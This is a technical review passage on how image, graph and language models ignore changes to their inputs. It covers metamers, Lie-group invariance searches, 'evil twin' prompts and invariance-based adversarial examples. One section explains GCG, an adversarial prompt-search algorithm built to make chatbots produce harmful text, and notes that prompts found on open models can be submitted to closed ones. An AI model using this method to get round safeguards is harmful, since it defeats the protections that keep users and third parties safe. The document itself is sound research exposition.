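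Another problem is that samples may not match the reference. Teterwak and colleagues fed their reconstructions back to the classifiers. When the adversarially trained network had classified a photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the standard network. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the reconstructions retain much of what the classifier uses. But about half fall outside the class pre-image, and therefore outside the smaller logit pre-image, so a difference between a photograph and its reconstruction doesn't prove that the network ignores that difference.

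Rombach and colleagues' training loss doesn't include a check of decoded samples against the network under study either. Their method also produces inexact matches because an invertible network preserves the number of dimensions. In the circle example, it would turn a two-dimensional cloud of random points into a thin ring around the circle, so most samples would score close to 25 but almost none exactly 25. Users can handle both problems by feeding every sample back through the network under study and discarding those outside the tolerance.

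Small differences between samples are also hard to interpret. Teterwak and colleagues' loss rewards realistic images that suit the logits, but doesn't reward variety, so a generator could ignore some of its random numbers and make the logits seem more informative than they are. Rombach and colleagues' loss partly protects against this by penalising the sampler for assigning a low probability to any training image.

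The training data doesn't fully determine what a generator can reconstruct, though. Teterwak and colleagues trained their generators only on ImageNet, but the one for the adversarially trained network could also reconstruct handwritten digits and pictures of clothes from other data sets. It did worse with photographs rotated by 90 degrees, badly distorting the animals in them. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier had lost the necessary information or the generator had never learned to draw animals on their sides.

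### Learning the strongest tolerated transformation

A named transformation avoids some of these problems, because anyone can apply it to a real image without a generator. Bunne and colleagues used the Invariant Transformer Net to search for the strongest affine changes that a fixed AlexNet tolerates. It has one small network that produces the colour matrix and another that produces the position matrix. Each receives two random control numbers, so different numbers should produce different transformations.

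The training loss rewards a matrix *A* for moving random unit vectors *x* as far as possible, measured by ‖*Ax* − *x*‖². The control numbers scale this reward. If AlexNet's accuracy on a batch of transformed images falls below its original level, training switches to reducing the classification loss. Otherwise, it continues to strengthen the transformation.

For a rotation of the plane by an angle *θ*, the reward is 2 − 2 cos *θ*, which is about 0.008 for a turn of 5 degrees, 2 for a quarter turn and 4 for a half turn. The loss therefore strongly favours large changes, but the system learned only small ones. It never rotated images by more than a few degrees or zoomed in strongly, and its colour changes were weak. It did learn to zoom out, which keeps most of the picture.

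AlexNet can tolerate stronger transformations than these for some objects, since it recognised oranges at any angle in Bunne and colleagues' other tests. The Invariant Transformer Net learned from several classes together, so it had to find transformations that suited most of them. Gradual training may also have prevented it from reaching some large transformations. A symmetrical object may be recognisable after a half turn, but training that increases the angle step by step must first pass through angles at which recognition fails.

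### Solving for a generator

*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) found transformations by solving equations rather than by training another network. It looked for Lie groups, which are continuous families of transformations, such as rotations by every possible angle. A matrix *h*, called a generator, describes such a family by giving the velocity *hx* at which each point *x* starts to move. Following these velocities for a time *t* multiplies the point by the matrix exponential exp(*th*).

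The output stays constant along this motion if the velocity is always perpendicular to the output's gradient:

∇*f*(*x*) · *hx* = 0

Each data point gives one linear equation for the unknown entries of *h*. LieGG stacks these equations into a matrix, which Moskalev and colleagues call the network polarization matrix, and finds its null space, the set of all solutions. Suppose, for example, that the score is *x*₁² + *x*₂², which depends only on distance from the origin. If the rows of *h* are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the velocity is (*ax*₁ + *bx*₂, *cx*₁ + *dx*₂).

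| Data point | Gradient | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2*a* = 0 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 8*d* = 0 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 18*a* + 24*b* + 24*c* + 32*d* = 0 |

The first two equations give *a* = 0 and *d* = 0, and the third then gives *c* = −*b*. Choosing *c* = 1 gives the velocity (−*x*₂, *x*₁), which rotates every point anticlockwise about the origin. At (3, 4) the velocity is (−4, 3), perpendicular to the gradient (6, 8). A quarter turn takes the point to (−4, 3), and a half turn to (−3, −4). Other multiples of the solution change only the speed or direction of rotation.

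Any other smooth function of the radius gives the same answer. Its gradient also points along the radius, so each equation is multiplied by a number, which doesn't change the solution unless that number is zero. One generator therefore describes the circle through (3, 4) and every other circle around the origin.

LieGG needs many data points because it looks for one rule that gives a harmless direction at every image, whereas an eigen-distortion describes a harmless direction at a single image. The equation from (3, 4) alone would leave three independent solutions, some of which fail at other points.

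A trained network rarely satisfies the equations exactly, so LieGG uses the singular value decomposition and looks for singular values close to zero. The smaller the singular value, the less a very small step of the corresponding transformation changes the output, on average over the data. This measures invariance only to first order, so showing that a network tolerates a rotation of 60 degrees still requires testing it on rotated images.

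### LieGG on trained networks

Moskalev and colleagues first trained a network on a function of two five-dimensional vectors that stays the same when both vectors rotate together. Such rotations have ten independent generators, and their method, LieGG, recovered them accurately. More training data made the network more invariant. LieGG also correctly identified the symmetry in an untrained network that had it built in.

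Images need a much smaller family of transformations, because a generator that freely mixed all 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit would have 784² = 614,656 unknown entries. Moskalev and colleagues instead used a matrix with four entries that moves pixel positions. Such a matrix can rotate, scale and shear an image, but it can't shift the image or change its colours.

LieGG was tested on networks trained to classify rotated digits. It recovered a nearly pure rotation from a six-layer network. For a two-layer network with a quarter as many parameters, the generator also included some scaling and shearing. The singular values didn't fall as close to zero as in the first experiment, so neither network was fully invariant to rotation.

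More accurate networks tended to be more invariant to rotation, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.49 between accuracy and the measured output change). Networks with the same accuracy could therefore differ in how invariant they were.

### Generators from a CIFAR-10 network

Finding rotation is less surprising when the training images contain rotated copies and the search allows only four parameters. Ko, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data*, used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and searched a far larger family of transformations. They trained a ResNet-18 with horizontal flips as the only augmentation, then searched for smooth image warps that left the network's features nearly unchanged.

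A small network assigned ten velocities to each position in the image. Following one set of velocities for a short time warped the image, and training adjusted the velocities to keep the ResNet's features similar. Penalties kept each warp smooth and made later warps differ from earlier ones, so the warps that change the features least should come first. The paper's formula has the wrong sign, because it minimises the similarity between features. Ko and colleagues presumably maximised it in practice, since their results would otherwise make little sense.

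In all three runs, the first six warps were almost exactly combinations of the six affine generators, which shift, scale and shear the image. In the run described in detail, two shifts came first, followed by approximate rotation and scaling. The other four warps mostly moved pixels near the edges. At least one of these changed the features considerably, so being among the ten isn't evidence that a warp is an invariance.

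The search could have returned many other smooth warps, so finding the affine ones is stronger evidence than if the search had been limited to them. But the result also depended on the design of the search, because the smoothness penalty ruled out abrupt local changes and a weighting based on the ResNet's sensitivity discouraged warps that moved only the background near the edges.

Ko and colleagues also used the learned warps to create extra training images. A new ResNet-18 trained with these images reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without augmentation and 95.1% with the usual flips and random crops.

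### Invariances outside the chosen family

A search for generators can find only invariances in the chosen family of transformations. Consider the score *x*₁ + *x*₂³. The points (8, 0), (7, 1) and (0, 2) all score 8, and every point in the plane lies on a smooth curve of equal scores. But LieGG's equations have only the solution *h* = 0, and allowing shifts as well adds no others. Someone might wrongly conclude that the score has no continuous invariance.

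Allowing squares in the velocity gives the answer, (−3*x*₂², 1). *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) allows such nonlinear terms by solving for generators built from a chosen library of functions. The method can also determine the number of independent generators. *Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs* (2026) instead learns new coordinates in which a complicated symmetry may become linear, much as rotation becomes a shift of the angle in polar coordinates. Both papers study systems that change over time rather than image classifiers.

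A larger family creates a new ambiguity. In *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields*, Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025) point out that multiplying a valid velocity by any function of position gives another valid velocity. For the circle, (−*x*₂, *x*₁) and (−*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁²) both keep the score constant, but the second moves points at uneven speeds. Shaw and colleagues propose searching only for transformations that preserve distances, which for the circle leaves only rotation at a steady speed.

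Other recent methods learn the symmetry while training the predictor. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns generators for augmenting the training data, and *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) builds the search for symmetries into the model's training. These methods can produce models whose invariances are easier to describe, but they don't reveal what an already trained network ignores.

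Named transformations are easy to understand and reuse because anyone can apply a rotation to a new photograph, vary the angle and check the network's output. But no rotation, recolouring or smooth warp can turn a photograph of a goose into one of a terrier with a faint pattern added, or a photograph of a bear into noise.

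## Graphs and text, where inputs are discrete

A search can recolour or warp a photograph gradually because pixel values can change by any small amount. Graphs and text don't allow this. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge is either present or absent. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no valid token halfway between two others. A program can still compute a gradient for these inputs, but it describes small changes that would not produce a valid graph or text.

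In the circle example, suppose both inputs to the score *x*₁² + *x*₂² must be whole numbers. Only 12 points then score 25. From the reference (3, 4), a perpendicular step to (2.6, 4.3) rounds back to (3, 4). A step twice as long reaches (2.2, 4.6), which rounds to (2, 5) and scores 29 instead of 25.

The gradient is also unreliable for predicting the effect of large changes. For example, it predicts that changing the first input from 3 to −3 will lower the score by 36, but the score stays at 25. Discrete searches therefore use gradients only to suggest which changes to try. They have to turn each candidate into a valid input and run it through the network to see its actual effect.

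### Metamers of graph neural networks

The input to a graph neural network is a graph in which every node has a list of features. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features may record which words each paper contains. Each layer updates a node's activations by combining them with those of its neighbours, and the last layer predicts a class for each node, such as the paper's topic.

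In October 2025, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, adapted Feather and colleagues' metamer search to these networks. In their main experiment, they kept the edges fixed and looked for new node features that produced the same activations. For features that can only be 0 or 1, the search works as follows:

1. Start with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the reference graph's features.
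2. Squash each number into a soft value between 0 and 1.
3. Set the largest soft values to 1 and the rest to 0. The share set to 1 starts at the reference graph's share and can change during the search.
4. Run these rounded features through the network and measure the squared normalised distance between the new activations and the reference's.
5. Compute the gradient as if step 3 had not happened, and use it to adjust the numbers from step 1. Repeat from step 2.

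Step 5 uses the straight-through estimator. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would give the search no direction. With the estimator, a soft value of 0.4 can rise over many rounds until it joins the largest values and its feature flips from 0 to 1. The activations then jump, and the match may get worse.

Xu and colleagues tested six architectures on five data sets: three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two networks of linked Wikipedia pages (Squirrel and Chameleon). The table gives average results for three of these when the search matched the first layer. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the new and original features, which is 100% for identical features. "Same class" is the percentage of nodes whose predicted class did not change.

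| Architecture | Cora: similarity | Cora: same class | PubMed: similarity | PubMed: same class | Squirrel: similarity | Squirrel: same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4 | 96.4 | 22.2 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 84.3 |
| ChebNet | 14.8 | 96.0 | 24.3 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 86.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 12.6 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 99.9 | 5.8 | 89.4 |
| GIN | 10.4 | 97.1 | 19.3 | 99.8 | 2.3 | 90.9 |
| GAT | 15.0 | 95.0 | 41.9 | 99.9 | 32.4 | 81.7 |
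| Graphormer | 14.8 | 94.6 | 42.7 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 82.8 |

All six networks assigned most nodes the same class as before after the search had replaced most of the nodes' features. GAT and Graphormer, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, tolerated less change on PubMed and Squirrel.

People can't recognise a paper's topic from hundreds of zeros and ones, so Xu and colleagues used cosine similarity instead of human judges. It shows that the features changed a lot, but not that the correct class changed. Another of their experiments suggests that much of the useful information survived. They trained each network on PubMed metamers and tested it on the original data. Accuracy was between 71% and 78%, compared with 76% to 78% after ordinary training. The largest drop was less than six percentage points, though they describe some of the drops as dramatic. Part of the information may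 have come from the edges, which the search did not alter.

To rank networks, Xu and colleagues combined the two percentages into a consistency score, which is high if both are high or both are low. One weakness is that a search that matches badly also raises the score. GCN's Squirrel metamers were less similar to the originals than its Cora metamers were, but it scored higher on Squirrel (19%) than on Cora (14%) because more of the Squirrel nodes changed class. Adversarial training, wider layers, extra connections that skip layers and a smoother replacement for ReLU all raised the score. These changes may have made the networks less invariant or the search harder. The score fell when the search matched deeper layers, in line with the results for images and sound.

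### How many changes a graph network should ignore

The theory behind these results uses the same subtraction as the level-set calculation for images. If a node's features, once combined with its neighbours', form a list of *d* numbers, and the Jacobian of the layer's activations has rank *r*, then *d* − *r* independent directions leave the activations unchanged to first order. PubMed has 500 features per node, so a layer with 64 units would leave at least 436 such directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that GAT and Graphormer do better because their learned weights raise *r*.

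This count assumes that features can vary continuously, which is true only of PubMed among the five data sets. With binary features, a free direction may not lead to any valid input. For example, the circle has a free direction at every point but only 12 points with whole-number inputs. The count also misses changes that cancel out when a node combines its neighbours' features, such as raising a feature in one neighbour and lowering it by the same amount in another.

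Xu and colleagues also tried changing the edges for GCN and ChebNet, using the same rounding method. The resulting graphs had a structural similarity of nearly 100% to the originals, but only about 80% of nodes kept their class. They concluded that metamers with different edges don't exist for these networks, although their abstract describes metamers that differ significantly in structure.

A search can fail even when there is something to find, especially when rounding can undo each step. The similarity measure is also misleading, because it counts patterns of connections without checking which nodes they belong to. Shuffling the positions of all the nodes would leave the similarity at 100% while giving most nodes new neighbours. The rewired graphs may therefore have differed from the originals much more than the measure indicates.

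Networks can still ignore edge changes in the weaker sense that their predicted class stays the same. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used random graphs generated by a known rule, so they could work out when an edge change should alter a node's class. All the graph networks they assessed sometimes kept the same prediction beyond that point, a fault they call over-robustness.

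### Prompts that produce nearly the same answers

Text has a larger search space, with about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Researchers often search it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm built to make chatbots produce harmful text. GCG represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to these entries estimates how the loss would change if another token took that place. GCG shortlists the most promising swaps, tests a random sample of them in the model, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

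Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG to look for prompts that have the same effect as an ordinary one but make no sense to people. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so they compared the probabilities that two prompts produce. If *p*\* is the original prompt, *p* the candidate and *d* an answer drawn from the model's response to *p*\*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of:

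log *P*(*d* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*d* | *p*)

The KL divergence between the answer distributions of the original and candidate prompts is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Its first term depends only on the original prompt, so the search can ignore it. Melamed and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original prompt and looked for the prompt that made those answers most likely.

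For comparison, GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 answers. For "Describe the star formation process", it guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 in Vicuna-7B. The search found a string containing "bundcules" and "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. Across 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

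GPT-4's guesses are a weak standard because they sometimes omit part of the instruction. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed a question that didn't ask for two ways. The garbled twin kept "aerate soil" and included "két", which is Hungarian for "two", so some of what looks like nonsense to an English speaker has the right meaning.

A divergence of 4 also isn't very small. If the logarithms are natural, an answer to the original prompt is typically about 55 times less likely under the twin. Someone who could compute both probabilities could often tell from one answer which prompt had produced it, even if a reader would find the two prompts' answers equally good.

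Melamed and colleagues then gave Vicuna's 100 twins to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 twins, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. This shows that the twins don't depend entirely on one model's quirks, but requiring a good answer is a looser test than requiring the same distribution of answers.

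### Which tokens a model ignores

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of such prompts matter. They searched for ten-token prompts that gave exactly the same continuation as an ordinary piece of text when the model always chose its most likely next token. They found 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B and could shorten 73% of them without changing the continuation, by an average of 2.6 tokens.

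They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of 10,000 common tokens. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation the same. The average was 303 substitutes but the median was 15, so a few tokens had a great many. When a token had few substitutes, they were often all related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Replacing the last token almost always changed the continuation.

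These counts form a rough invariance map for text, using the number of harmless substitutes instead of the width of an interval. As with pixels, though, individually harmless substitutions may not be harmless when combined.

Melamed and colleagues had found instead that twins depended on nearly all their tokens, even more than ordinary prompts did. But the two studies used different tests. Melamed and colleagues replaced each token with a marker for an unknown word and counted any shift in the answer probabilities. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements and checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same, which it can do even when the probabilities shift considerably.

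Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens from passages of ordinary text without changing the model's continuation.

### Why two prompts almost never match exactly

A layer can give exactly the same activations to very different images. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens with prompts in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. Their theorem concerns the hidden state at the last token, which is the final list of activations the model uses to predict the next token.

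A model with one weight *w* and the output *x*₁ + *wx*₂ shows the idea. If the inputs can be any numbers, each output has a whole line of equivalent inputs. If they have to be whole numbers, two different inputs can share an output only when *w* is a ratio of whole numbers. A weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one. The proof for transformers follows the same reasoning:

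1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's parts are analytic (smooth functions that a power series can describe around every point), so is this function.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
3. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states. The function therefore isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights almost surely give the prompts different states.
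4. A model accepts finitely many prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.
5. Gradient descent almost surely can't push the weights into a set of measure zero, so the prompts still have different states after any finite number of training steps.

The proof does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, or models in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same numerical representation. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision. If a computer stored *w* = √2 as 1.41, the inputs (0, 0) and (141, −100) would both give zero.

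Limited precision makes some collisions unavoidable. The hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. Nearly all those prompts would be random strings, though, and the calculation doesn't show how to find a colliding pair.

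Tests on real text have found no collisions at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They also added every possible next token to ten prompts with similar hidden states, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits.

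Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds each. It needs the hidden state at every position, not just the last.

The theorem covers only inputs made of actual tokens, so it doesn't contradict the existence of metamers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible if the input can be any list of numbers. The theorem also doesn't show that a model uses every difference it preserves. With *w* = √2, the outputs for (0, 0) and (17, −12) differ by only 0.03.

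In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) sketch an extension of the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities. Under that extension, exact invariance would leave almost every prompt equivalent only to itself, so a useful definition for text has to allow some difference. For example, two prompts could count as equivalent if their KL divergence is at most *ε*. Requiring the same continuation instead would give a different set of equivalent prompts.

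### Prompt searches in 2026

The divergence also has to be small on the right questions. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They looked for a prompt that made 10,000 of the resulting answers as likely as possible, which is essentially the evil-twin objective. Their method, SALVE, first optimises a list of vectors that don't have to correspond to tokens. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. The table gives averages over four animals, with five runs for each.

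| Prompt | Loss on new number lists | How often the model names the animal as its favourite | Recovered prompts that mention the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| No instruction | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

The gibberish prompt that GCG found closed almost half the gap in loss between no instruction and the original instruction, but had hardly any effect on the model's favourite animal. A prompt can therefore come fairly close to matching another on one kind of question and have almost no effect on a different kind.

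Many methods optimise free vectors and then replace each one with the nearest token, which can undo what the search achieved. SALVE avoids this problem by using the model to produce the words. There may also be no text that fits, since *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce.

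Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute the gibberish to the objective, which rewards a prompt for making an answer likely but not for being likely text itself. They added a term for how likely the prompt is as text, and sampled prompts by repeatedly inserting, deleting and replacing tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B and 371 question-and-answer pairs, their prompts were more fluent than those from GCG, but made the right answers slightly less likely than the real questions did. As with image priors, the results are readable partly because the method favours readable ones, so they don't show that unreadable equivalents are rare.

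These 2026 experiments used open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. No published search for equivalent prompts appears to cover a frontier model from 2026, and the graph metamers seem to have had no follow-up. GCG needs gradients, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Researchers could still find twins on an open model and submit them to a closed one, as Melamed and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

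## When the ignored change alters the right answer

A search can show that a network ignores a change, but not whether it should. In the circle example, the score *x*₁² + *x*₂² is the same at (3, 4) and (−3, −4). This invariance is correct if the right answer, as given by the oracle, depends only on a point's distance from the origin, but it is a fault if the answer depends on whether the first input is positive.

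Jacobsen and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that changes the oracle's answer but not the network's output. That output can be a chosen layer's activations, the logits or the predicted class.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the predicted class and adds two conditions. First, the altered input must lie within a fixed distance of the reference. Without this limit, any ordinary 3 that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance-based adversarial example of every correctly classified 8. Second, the oracle must give the altered input a new label rather than reject it as unrecognisable, so a metamer that looks like noise doesn't count.

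### A blind spot on two spheres

In the spheres task, each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre. The right answer is the sphere the point lies on, which can be determined exactly. This answer changes if the point moves to the other sphere, but not if it rotates about the centre.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier computed a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates and compared it with a threshold. Measured this way, a random point on the outer sphere typically has a length of 1.3 × √(490/500), or about 1.29, and one on the inner sphere about 0.99. A threshold of, say, 1.15 separates nearly all of them, so the classifier was almost 100% accurate on test points despite ignoring ten coordinates.

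The blind spot causes a different error on each sphere:

- **From the inner sphere:** lengthening the hidden part of a typical point from 0.14 to 0.84 moves it to the outer sphere. The visible length stays at 0.99, so the classifier still answers "inner". This is an invariance-based adversarial example.
- **From the outer sphere:** a point can stay on the sphere while some of its length moves into the hidden coordinates. Once the visible length falls below the threshold, the classifier wrongly answers "inner". This is an ordinary adversarial example.

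Each attack works from only one of the spheres. A point on the inner sphere never has a visible length above 1, so moving it along that sphere can't change the network's answer. A correctly classified outer point already has a visible length above 1, so it can't reach the inner sphere without reducing that length. Someone who ran only ordinary attacks on inner points would find no fault.

### Swapping the part a classifier does not use

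In the spheres classifier, the ignored coordinates are known in advance. To find what a trained image classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that can run backwards, the fully invertible RevNet. Earlier invertible classifiers lost information in a final step that reduced many numbers to a few logits. The fully invertible RevNet instead turns an image of *d* numbers into a code of *d* numbers, uses *C* of them as the logits for the *C* classes, and leaves the other *d* − *C* unused.

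Their search, metameric sampling, needs no optimisation:

1. Run two images through the network to get their codes.
2. Keep the logits from the first code, *z*ₛ, and the unused variables from the second, *z*ₙ.
3. Run the network backwards on the combined code to get a new image.

The new image has the same logits as the first image, apart from rounding errors, but it can still look like the second. In a small example, the logit is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the unused variable is *x*₁ − *x*₂. The input (3, 1) then has the code (4, 2), and (1, 5) has the code (6, −4). Combining the first input's logit with the second's unused variable gives the code (4, −4), which corresponds to the input (0, 4). This is about 1.4 from the second input and 4.2 from the first.

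Jacobsen and colleagues first tried the method on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. Their network classified all 100,000 validation points correctly. But in the plane through a data point and its swapped version, they could move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the variables the logits didn't use, also reached 100% accuracy and did not have this fault in that plane, so the code contained the information the logits were missing.

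On MNIST and ImageNet, the swapped images looked like the source image for the unused variables, sometimes with coloured artefacts. Jacobsen and colleagues could therefore combine almost any visible content with any set of logits. These images show a mismatch with the oracle only if people see the source image's class in them. The researchers judged this by eye rather than with a panel.

An ordinary ResNet152 can't run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues used gradients to search for similar images. They adjusted each starting image for 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of a reference image, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The logits matched only approximately, but the images again showed content unrelated to the reference. The fault therefore isn't limited to invertible networks, though each of these images can also be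 described as an attack on its starting image.

### Why cross-entropy does not require every relevant feature

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right class. Jacobsen and colleagues explain the fault with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an invertible network and the label *y*:

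*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ) + *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ)

The last term is the information that the unused variables add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training raises *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ). If one feature determines the label, the logits can maximise this quantity using that feature alone, and the other features then add nothing.

Jacobsen and colleagues built such a case, called shiftMNIST. In one version, every training digit has an extra pixel whose position reveals the digit's class. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The pixel and the digit's shape each provide all of it, so a network that reads only the pixel gets a perfect training score. In the other version, each class has its own background texture. The test images have no extra pixel in the first version and shuffled textures in the second.

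The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second network, the nuisance classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the unused variables. The main network is trained to classify correctly from the logits and to make the nuisance classifier fail. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the main network and the nuisance classifier give to the right class, the loss is −log *p* + log *q*, which the main network is trained to lower and the nuisance classifier to raise. A further term encourages the logits and the unused variables to be independent.

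| Network and loss | Error without the extra pixel | Error with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvements of almost 38 and about 28 percentage points are the differences between the last row and the ResNet. The new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points compared with the same invertible network trained with cross-entropy. On ordinary MNIST, swapping the unused variables after training with the new loss changed a digit's style but not its class.

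Jacobsen and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when the data change after training. It has three assumptions:

- After training, the unused variables contain no information about the label.
- The change in the data doesn't add any such information to them.
- Knowing the unused variables doesn't make the logits more informative. This excludes cases such as a label that depends on whether two bits differ, with one bit in each part of the code.

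As printed, the theorem's conclusion is that the logits still contain as much information about the label as the original images did. The proof supports only the weaker conclusion that they contain as much as the changed images do. If a change erased the digit, for example, the logits couldn't preserve information about it. The theorem also concerns information rather than accuracy. A network that swapped its answers for 3 and 8 would be wrong about both digits, but its logits would still determine the label.

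The first assumption did not hold in practice. On MNIST, the nuisance classifier's test error rose from 0.34% with cross-entropy to 27.7% with the new loss. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the unused variables still contained much information about the digit. A weak nuisance classifier could make them seem less informative than they are, so Jacobsen and colleagues also checked the result by swapping variables.

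### When robustness forces a network to ignore the answer

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for all images within a distance *ε* of a training image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single *ε* can be right if the distance doesn't match the oracle's judgements. Suppose the smallest change that alters the right answer has size *ε*\*. If *ε* is larger than *ε*\*, training teaches the network to give the same answer for two inputs with different right answers. If *ε* is smaller, the network may still react to harmless changes larger than *ε*.

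Two images can be close in pixel distance and still belong to different classes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by the same pixel distance as adding imperceptible noise to the original. A distance that always put inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would avoid this problem, but finding one is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, anyone could store one example of each class and classify each new image by its nearest example.

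A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical model shows how a network can ignore the input that determines the right answer and still be accurate. The right answer is the sign of the first input, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. The second input is 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the first input's in the training data, but not in general.

If the answer must survive changes of up to 0.99 in each input, a classifier that relies on the first input fails, because such a change can take that input from 0.5 to −0.49. A classifier that uses the sign of the second input passes, because that input can fall only from 1 to 0.01. But at (−0.1, 1) this classifier still answers "positive", although the right answer is now "negative". Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is a similar feature in MNIST. It helps to identify an 8 in that data set and survives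 changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it is of little use for identifying handwritten digits in general.

### Breaking a certified defence

To test the argument on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits without using any network. For each digit, an algorithm searched the training images of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then blended the digit towards that match without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

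Forty people classified the images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Largest change per pixel (range 0 to 1) | Automated attacks that succeeded | Hand-made attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The main target was a defence that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It comes with a proof that the network classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, provided the original labels remain correct. On the automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% (the figure in the paper's introduction; its detailed results give 63%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%.

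A network that never changed its answer would score about the same, because people relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same in a region where the right answer changes.

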